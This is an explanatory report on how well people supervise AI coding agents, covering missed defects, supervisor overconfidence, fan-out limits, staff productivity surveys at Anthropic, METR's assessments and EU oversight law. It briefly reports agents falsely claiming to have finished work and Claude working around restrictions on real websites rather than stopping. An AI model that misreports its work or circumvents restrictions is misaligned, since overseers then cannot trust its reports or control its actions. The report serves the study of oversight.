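Participants' average confidence barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09. It was more accurate in the second round only because they had become better at finding defects. They apparently checked the second batch of code better because they had just learned that they could be wrong about finished code.

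### How far the result applies to working supervisors

The participants were aged 19 to 35, and 23 of the 36 rated themselves as intermediate programmers. They worked on single functions with one agent at a time, whereas a professional supervisor may have several agents running and must check changes that spread over many files. Defects are harder to find in larger changes. But professionals often know their project well, and many have a colleague who reviews the code after them.

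The stakes were also low, which could explain some of the missed defects. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if a mistake had mattered. Low stakes don't explain the confidence ratings as well, because someone who knows they checked only lightly can still give a low rating.

Finally, the researchers designed every silent defect to pass the checks. Real agents make such mistakes at an unknown rate, and a team with better tests would catch some of them. The experiment can show that people failed to notice defects that the tests missed, but not how often this happens at work.

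### Is the misjudgement specific to AI?

The idea that AI makes developers overconfident about their code goes back to a study of an earlier kind of tool. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks in which a careless solution would be insecure. Thirty-three of the participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. The other 14 worked without AI.

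In one task, participants had to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. If the function puts the name directly into a database command, an attacker can enter a name that contains another command, such as one that deletes the records. Of the participants who had the assistant, 36% wrote code with this weakness, compared with 7% of those who didn't.

The group with the assistant wrote less secure code than the group without it on four of the five tasks, but on average gave its own answers higher security ratings on all five. Within the group with the assistant, people who wrote insecure solutions trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones did. However, the difference in security across all five tasks fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers accounted for experience and training.

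Later experiments have mostly not found that AI makes code less secure, but developers still overrate the security of what they produce. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it, after telling them that security would count. None of the working solutions was fully secure. In the simpler task, setting up an encrypted connection, no developer made the program check that it had reached the right server. Only three of the 22 who did this task without Copilot, and one of the 22 who did it with Copilot, acknowledged that their code was insecure. The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments.

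If developers are about as unaware of the faults in code they wrote themselves, then having an agent write the code may not make their judgement any worse, but it does give them more code to judge and less knowledge of how each part came about.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that developers' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their code. In the study, 159 developers, most of them freelancers, each built part of a website with user accounts, either without AI or with the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. The researchers scored the working solutions from 0 to 5 for security. The averages were 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but those who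 felt more capable of writing secure code did not. This study measured developers' general confidence, whereas the silent-defect experiment measured their confidence in a particular solution.

Developers can also miss deliberate sabotage. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with 30 professionals in which those using a tampered AI tool were more likely to write insecure code.

### Judging whether a check is right

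Some researchers hope that, instead of reading all of an agent's code, people can check short statements, written by AI, of what the code must do. In Python, such a statement is called an assertion, and the program stops with an error if it is false. For the billing function, an assertion might be that a charge and an equal refund leave a total of zero.

Reviewing AI-written assertions can reveal defects only if people can tell a correct assertion from a faulty one. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each judged ten AI-written assertions alongside the functions they described. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answer was right or wrong.

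The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (hits) and 26% of the correct ones (false alarms), which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They could distinguish correct from incorrect assertions only weakly, and they leaned towards accepting. They were also faster to accept an incorrect assertion than to reject one, taking 97 seconds on average compared with 123.

One function had to return the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked sensible but raised an error when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. To find the fault, a person has to think of a list with a repeated item, just as someone checking the billing code has to think of a refund.

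Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy. When an explanation omitted one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99) and less accurate than with a complete one. Agents' summaries could affect supervisors in the same way if they omit a condition, though the programmers in this experiment were not supervising agents.

Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience helped, but Python skill did help in the silent-defect experiment. Skill may matter more when people can run tests than when they only read. Neither study had enough highly experienced participants to settle the question.

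The programmers may have leaned towards accepting because they trusted AI, or because it is harder to show that a statement is wrong than to agree with it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed code correction labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But people accepted more incorrect proposals when the surrounding code was complex.

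Other labels can influence reviewers without their knowledge. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students rated code changes labelled high or low priority. They rated the quality of the high-priority changes higher, even though the experiment controlled for actual quality, and did not report that the priority had influenced their decisions.

### Faults that appear only later

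A supervisor can test whether code works, but it is harder to judge how easy the code will be to change next year, and a wrong judgement takes longer to come to light. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured ease of change directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other developers, who were new to the code, then had to extend the results without AI.

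If AI had made the code worse, the second group should have struggled with it. The researchers found no significant difference in how long the work took or in the quality of the result, so any benefit or harm from AI was probably small. But the experiment took place in late 2024, when developers still worked closely with their assistants and had usually seen the code as it was written. It is weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote alone and a supervisor only skimmed.

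### General doubt and particular confidence

Most developers know that they miss defects. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software, all but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and over three quarters said this had happened more than once or twice. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors.

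A developer may expect to miss one defect in every twenty changes and still be confident about the change on the screen, because they have no particular reason to suspect it. Their general doubt then doesn't affect what they do unless it leads them to check every change in some fixed way.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a similar gap between worry and action. Most of its 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet when they programmed with it, none mentioned security in their first instructions, and only two noticed security problems on their own.

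Reviewers also say they hold agents' work to strict standards. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests, and 61% said they require more evidence when an AI has written the code. For such code, 55% would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for code written by a person. Participants in the silent-defect experiment often skipped this kind of checking, although it worked when they did it. The two studies involved different people, and reviewing someone else's pull request may encourage more suspicion than finishing one's own task. But the reviewers were describing their own standards, which is weak evidence of what they do in practice.

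Supervisors also can't rely on the agent to warn them of a possible defect. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions between developers and coding agents, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty about their work. Supervisors who check the work closely only when they have doubts or the agent expresses them will therefore seldom do so.

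## How many agents can one person supervise?

In the experiments on missed defects, each person checked one agent's work at a time. A supervisor with several agents has to divide their attention, so adding agents may change how much work gets finished and how well the supervisor checks it. Researchers who study people controlling several robots have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working at once.

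### Calculating fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention. For a simple robot that drives in one direction until it meets a tree, it ends at the tree. Interaction time is how long the person must then attend to the robot before leaving it again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

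fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's time. Each agent takes up a fifth of the supervisor's day, so one person can keep five agents busy. If the supervisor reviews the code properly and needs 15 minutes each time, one person can keep about two agents busy (20 ÷ 15 + 1 = 2.3). The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues most often ran three sessions, which would correspond to 10 minutes each time.

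We can't tell from the formula whether five agents are better than two. In the following example, a fully occupied supervisor works for eight hours, 5% of the agents' changes contain a silent defect, and a 15-minute review catches twice as many defects as a 5-minute one (the catch rates are invented).

| | 5-minute visits | 15-minute visits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents one person can keep busy | 5 | 2.3 |
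| Changes finished in a day | 96 | 32 |
| Silent defects among them | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| Defects that get through | 3.4 | 0.6 |

With shorter visits, the supervisor finishes three times as many changes and lets through about five times as many defects. If each defect takes five hours to fix later, the additional repairs take almost 14 hours. Shorter visits are worthwhile only if the 64 extra changes are worth more than that time.

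Better agents can work alone for longer, but they usually produce more code to review in that time, which limits the gain in fan-out. An agent that worked for two hours and still needed only 15 minutes of attention would allow a fan-out of nine. But suppose each visit takes 3 minutes for instructions, plus 0.6 minutes of reading for every minute the agent has worked. After 20 minutes of work, the visit takes 15 minutes and fan-out is 2.3. After two hours, it takes 75 minutes and fan-out is 2.6. However long the agent works, fan-out stays below 1 ÷ 0.6 + 1, or about 2.7, unless the supervisor reads faster or reads less.

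The ratio of reading time to working time is uncertain. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, each minute of writing takes 3.5 minutes to read, which would limit fan-out to about 1.3. Agents also spend time running tests and searching through files, so the ratio for a whole task is lower.

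Experiments with robots show that fan-out depends heavily on the machines and their task. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people compete for cash prizes by guiding simulated robots through a maze to find targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. On average, 1.5 were moving at a time when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when they could plan a way around nearby ones. In a less cluttered maze, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Coding agents are equally unlikely to have a single maximum, since updating a hundred similar files needs far less guidance than designing a new payment system.

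### Queues, switching and lost awareness

In the first example, one person can supervise five agents without keeping any of them waiting only if the agents finish in turn. Suppose instead that the agents' working time and the supervisor's time vary randomly around their averages of 20 and 5 minutes (following exponential distributions, the usual assumption in simple queueing models). An agent that needs attention then waits an average of about 6 minutes while the supervisor deals with others. On average, 3.2 agents are working at any moment instead of four, yet the supervisor is still idle for a fifth of the time.

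Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, discuss a version of the formula that adds waiting time to interaction time. Waiting time includes waits in the queue, waits during an interaction, and waits because the person hasn't noticed that a robot needs help. With a 6-minute wait, the fan-out in the example drops from five to 20 ÷ (5 + 6) + 1, or 2.8. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because three agents would spend less time queuing than five would.

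Busy people also seem to take longer to turn to a machine that needs them. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment in which 74 people supervised simulated vehicles. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of delays in switching attention. A computer model of the task made more accurate predictions when it included this relationship.

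In programming, a delay before the supervisor checks on an agent often does little harm. An agent that has stopped to ask a question just sits idle, and a finished pull request can stay unread until the afternoon. The delay does more harm when the agent should have asked a question but continued on a wrong assumption.

Switching between agents takes time too. According to Olsen and Goodrich, a person returning to a robot has to choose which one to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do, and give it a command. They thought that regaining the context was probably the main limit on how many robots one person could control, however capable the robots became. A programmer returning to an agent has to remember what it was supposed to do, which approach it chose, and what they last told it.

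Olsen and Wood found indirect evidence that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. They couldn't time people's thinking, so they calculated the effort per interaction from how long each robot stayed active and how many were active at once. When they slowed down one type of robot, people kept an average of 4.4 robots moving instead of 1.6, and the calculated effort per interaction was about 40% higher. If supervising more coding agents similarly lengthened each visit from 5 minutes to 7, fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.9.

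### When people lose track

To test how performance changes with the number of robots, Crandall and Cummings had twelve people direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots for eight minutes at a time. The robots had to carry objects out of a maze before it "blew up". Whenever a robot reached an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for inspecting the robot's camera or laser data. Participants scored a point for each object carried out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

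The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams. Scores peaked between four and six robots. As the teams grew, participants became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

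The fan-out formula didn't predict this result consistently. Its estimate of how many robots a person could handle was higher when the researchers measured the two times with more robots. Interaction time hardly changed, but people with more robots left each one alone for longer. Some of this was an improvement, since people with only two robots tended to interfere more than they needed to. The version of the formula that included waiting times gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low.

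Measuring neglect time by watching people work can overstate how many agents they can supervise. If a supervisor forgets a coding session for an hour and the agent keeps running, the measured neglect time goes up, and so does the number of agents the supervisor can apparently handle. A safe neglect time would end when the agent started to go wrong, even if it still seemed to be making progress. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that approaches its target quickly but is entering a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can pass one test after another while it builds the wrong feature.

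The closest comparison for missed defects is a simulated search for disaster victims. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, by Velagapudi, Sycara and colleagues, people steered 4, 8 or 12 robots and looked for victims through the robots' cameras. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and got worse from 8 to 12, while workload rose with each increase.

Other participants did only half of the job, either steering the robots or searching with the cameras. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* reports that people who did both couldn't manage 12 robots. They found only half as many victims as those who only searched, but explored roughly as much of the site as those who only steered. They evidently kept the robots moving but searched less well. Someone with many coding agents could similarly keep every session busy but read less of the code.

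Coding agents need much less steering than these robots, so a limit of eight or twelve doesn't apply to them. The robot experiments also lasted minutes, and a stationary robot is easier to notice than a faulty function. The experiments are better evidence for the general pattern that adding machines helps up to a point, then makes people worse at the work that only people can do.

### An experiment with a supervision dashboard

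Better software could make it easier to keep track of several agents. In mid-August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a tool they designed after their interviews. It suggests which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer.

The 16 participants had much less practice at running agents in parallel than the developers in the interviews, and all but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, and the order varied between participants. They had 20 minutes for the six tickets in each application. Two tickets required changes to the same file, and another two depended on each other, so at most four could sensibly run at once.

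| Measure | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

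Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their peak. The small increases in the last two rows were not statistically significant, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants' trust in the agents' output didn't change significantly either.

The gain was smaller among people who completed all six tickets both times. Their average time fell from 15.9 to 12.4 minutes, which is about 28% more tickets per minute. There were only six tickets, so they couldn't have shown a larger gain by completing more. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they learned from it when they later worked without it, so the experiment may have understated the benefit somewhat.

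The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because ParallelPilot also used a language model to divide the work. Participants with Copilot alone had to ask for a plan or make one themselves. One participant said the tool was better at planning parallel work than they were.

More importantly, participants didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that each reported ticket matched a real change in the code, but they didn't measure how accurately participants verified the work. The experiment therefore left out most of the work in the earlier example's 15-minute visit. It shows that people can keep more agents moving with a better display, but they might not be able to check the work of even one more agent.

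When the researchers asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but a supervisor still has to look at the code to judge whether it is right. One participant noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" with ParallelPilot and was less likely to inspect the work deeply, and another described "giving up my internal representation".

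Two participants said that in their usual setups, where the tool didn't track the agents for them, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they returned to it, and this refreshed their memory of the work. Switching between sessions is tiring and slow, but some of the effort goes into understanding the code. A tool that removes all of that effort could let people run more agents but leave them less able to step in when one goes wrong.

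Warnings on a display may not be enough to prevent this. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit warning from a monitor.

### Less work, but demanding work

The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues suggests that supervising agents can be hard even when they save people work. In the survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Both were true of half of all respondents (101).

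The two answers are compatible, because an agent may save a developer four hours of typing and searching but leave two hours of difficult decisions. Respondents most often rated understanding and reviewing other people's or agents' code as very or extremely demanding (59%), followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and coping with doubts about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

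The fan-out formula does not account for fatigue. A supervisor who runs as many agents as it allows has no break between decisions. Few people could keep that up for eight hours, so the figure is better read as a maximum for a short period. The vigilance decrement might lower it further for someone who mostly watches a list of sessions, but nobody has measured how quickly supervisors of coding agents tire.

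Supervisors under this strain may lower their standards for accepting code. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement tended to be stronger among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the other eight activities showed no clear relationship. The survey can't show whether strain leads people to approve such code or approving it makes later supervision harder.

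A dashboard also depends partly on what the agents report. In the same survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. If a quarter of the sessions marked "completed" are unfinished, a supervisor who relies on that label will start new work too early and have to return to the old task after forgetting its details.

Wu and colleagues did not compare these ratings with the number of agents people ran, so their survey can't show how many agents are too many to supervise. Individual programmers have proposed limits from their own experience. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts the limit at three or four sessions, with fewer for unfamiliar design problems than for routine changes. Osmani also repeats Simon Willison's remark that running four agents leaves a person worn out by 11 a.m.

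These are anecdotes, and their agreement on three or four agents may partly reflect programmers reading each other's advice. Osmani recommends watching for when confidence in the accepted code starts to drop. That could be a useful sign of fatigue, but it is a poor test of whether someone is missing defects. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were confident about most of the faulty code they submitted. A supervisor could therefore run far more agents than they can check without feeling less confident.

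### Counting missed defects as agents are added

None of these studies both varied the number of coding agents and counted the defects that supervisors missed. An experiment that did both would have to plant defects, as the studies of one agent did, and vary the team size, as the studies of robots did.

Researchers could have experienced developers each supervise one, two, four and eight agents in separate sessions, in random order. To make the sessions comparable, they could record real agents' work beforehand and replay it, with silent defects planted in randomly chosen changes. The replayed agents would also need to ask questions and report their progress, because these interruptions are part of the supervisor's workload. Participants would have to accept or reject every change, earning money for correct decisions and losing some for each defect they accepted.

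The main result would be the catch rate for each number of agents. Researchers should also count how often people reject sound code, since someone with eight agents could reach a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything. A confidence rating after each decision would show whether supervisors know when they have taken on too many agents.

A fall in the catch rate could have two causes. People with eight agents have less time for each change, and they have to switch between tasks. To tell these causes apart, some participants could review the same changes in the same total time, but one after another. If they caught as many defects as people with one agent, switching would be the problem, and software that helps people regain context might solve it. If they did as badly as people with eight agents, lack of time would be the problem, and supervisors would need more time or fewer changes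 to review.

The experiment would take a lot of reviewers' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 170 planted defects for each number of agents tested, and more if some participants are much better reviewers than others. If one change in ten contained a defect, participants would have to review 1,700 changes for each number of agents, which would take 425 hours at 15 minutes per change. Planting defects in half of the changes would reduce this to 85 hours, but participants would soon learn to expect them and would probably check more carefully than they do at work.

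## What AI companies and regulators can rest on a human supervisor

AI companies ask their staff how much faster AI has made them and use the answers to judge whether AI is speeding up their own research, which works only if the answers are accurate. Companies and regulators also count a supervisor's approval as protection against faulty or harmful work by an agent, but it protects people only if the supervisor would have caught a serious fault.

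### Staff surveys at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, new models arrive sooner and there is less time to make each one safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do, therefore includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

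Anthropic has published several staff estimates in system cards, the documents it releases with new models. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes the earliest of the figures below, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the latest.

| Model | How much faster staff said it made them |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, survey of 16 staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times, range 1.3 to 8 times |
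| Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times on average |

The last figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, in which staff voted with emoji.

These numbers describe people's own work, which can speed up far more than the company's research. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing code for an experiment and three days waiting for a model to train. An agent that makes the coding five times as fast cuts the project from 5 days to 3.4, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Two very different estimates from February 2026 could therefore both have been right: half of the surveyed staff said Opus 4.6 had at least doubled their productivity, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%.

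There is no agreed way to convert a gain in staff productivity into a gain in overall progress. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Forecasters outside the company estimate that a gain of 3.5- to 8-fold would be enough. If the lowest estimate is right, the 4-fold gain that staff reported would already have been cause for alarm, because it would be enough to double progress.

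Anthropic also warns in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### METR's criticism of one survey

Anthropic also used the survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on staff judgment because the model had scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

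The worst problem was the choice of answers. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 chose it sincerely, Anthropic could conclude only that each thought the model would probably fall short.

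Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only the high answers can still bias a survey, because it corrects misreadings that made answers too high but not those that made them too low.

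The wording might also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Another reason for METR's scepticism was that its own trials had shown how hard it is for people to judge AI's effect on their work.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

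METR also objected that the survey focused on the wrong danger. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction would not replace the researchers, but it could still make progress much faster.

### What METR relied on in November

METR staff spent over eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They studied how quickly the models had improved, and gave little weight to estimates from Anthropic's own staff. The evidence included benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers, records of AI use and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

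The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
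|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. And the estimate applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, not to work that is much harder to score, such as deciding which experiment to run.

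METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI's extra help, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

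Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration. Readers therefore can't check the overall judgement, and METR concedes that they have to rely on it more than is ideal.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the material removed from METR's report. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions in a letter from Pip White dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). It declined to give the committee the full report because, it said, the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. METR's estimate is much better founded than an emoji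 poll, but legislators still have to accept it on trust.

### Why an error in either direction matters

If a company measured its research by its staff's 12-fold estimate, it would conclude that it had passed its threshold long ago. It might delay harmless models and spend its safety budget on the wrong danger. Its staff and the public would also have less reason to believe the next warning.

Discounting the answers too heavily is at least as dangerous. The post on Opus 4.5 already raised the suspicion that the staff's figures were inflated, which was reasonable after METR's first trial, but real acceleration followed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

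Suppose a safety team needs a year to prepare for models one step more capable than today's, and at the old pace such models would arrive in a year. If the team assumes a speed-up of 1.3 times, it will expect them in about nine months. If the true speed-up is 2 times, they will arrive in six months, and the team will have about a third less time than it planned for.

No standard discount can fix this. To turn the 12 times from the October polls into METR's 2 times, we would have to divide by six. The same correction would turn the median answer for Opus 4.6, a doubling, into a slowdown to a third of normal speed. The polls and METR's estimate measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't even tell us how far the staff misjudged their own work. They could be right that they finish their tasks 12 times as fast, especially if they count tasks they would never have done by hand. (In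 METR's survey of technical workers, too, the reported speed gain was larger than the value gain.)

Small errors matter most when a company is close to its threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this assessment. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

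A company that applies its threshold literally could treat figures of 1.97 and 2 quite differently, although the difference is trivial beside an uncertainty that runs from 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes further and believes that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed. A company in this position would do better to prepare for the threshold well before its best estimate reaches it.

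### More changes, more missed defects

Even a supervisor whose attention never declines will let more defects through as agents produce more code. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes carry a silent defect and reviewers catch 40% of these, close to the average in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Then 3 of every 100 changes will pass review with a silent defect.

| Changes a week | Catch rate | Silent defects | Caught | Let through |
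|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 500 | 40% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 500 | 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The reviewers in the second row are as good as those in the first, but users encounter five times as many defects. A manager who tracks only the share of accepted changes that turn out to be faulty will see about 3% in both cases and may think nothing has changed.

For only 3 defects to get through in 500 changes, either the reviewers would have to catch 88% of the defects, or the agents would have to improve until only 1% of their changes were faulty. The reviewers are unlikely to get that much better when they have less time for each change. One person who spends a 40-hour week on reviews has 24 minutes for each of 100 changes, but less than 5 minutes for each of 500.

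A second reviewer helps less than we might expect, because reviewers tend to find the same defects easy. If two people each catch 40% of defects, and one person's chance of catching a defect doesn't depend on whether the other catches it, together they catch 64%, and 9 of 25 defects get through. Now suppose half the defects are obvious enough that each reviewer catches 80% of them, and the other half depend on a requirement that neither reviewer knows. Each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%, and 13 of 25 get through.

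How much this matters depends on what the code is used for. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that nobody, including the AI, fully understands some of the code agents now write, but that unreliable code is not catastrophic in much of AI research. A faulty chart can waste a researcher's afternoon. The same number of defects in software that controls payments or monitors the agents themselves could do far more harm.

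### Harm that happens before the review

Reviewing code before it is merged does not protect against what an agent does while it works. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

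For actions like this, how quickly people detect them matters as well as the catch rate. If an agent takes a harmful action once a week and people find out after two months, it will have acted eight or nine times before anyone can respond. If they find out the next day, it will probably have acted only once. The catch rate is 100% in both cases if the team eventually discovers every such action.

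If a company cuts off internet access for agents that don't need it, those agents can't take harmful actions on other people's websites, so the company can depend less on someone noticing such actions in time.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

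Under the article, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

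Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

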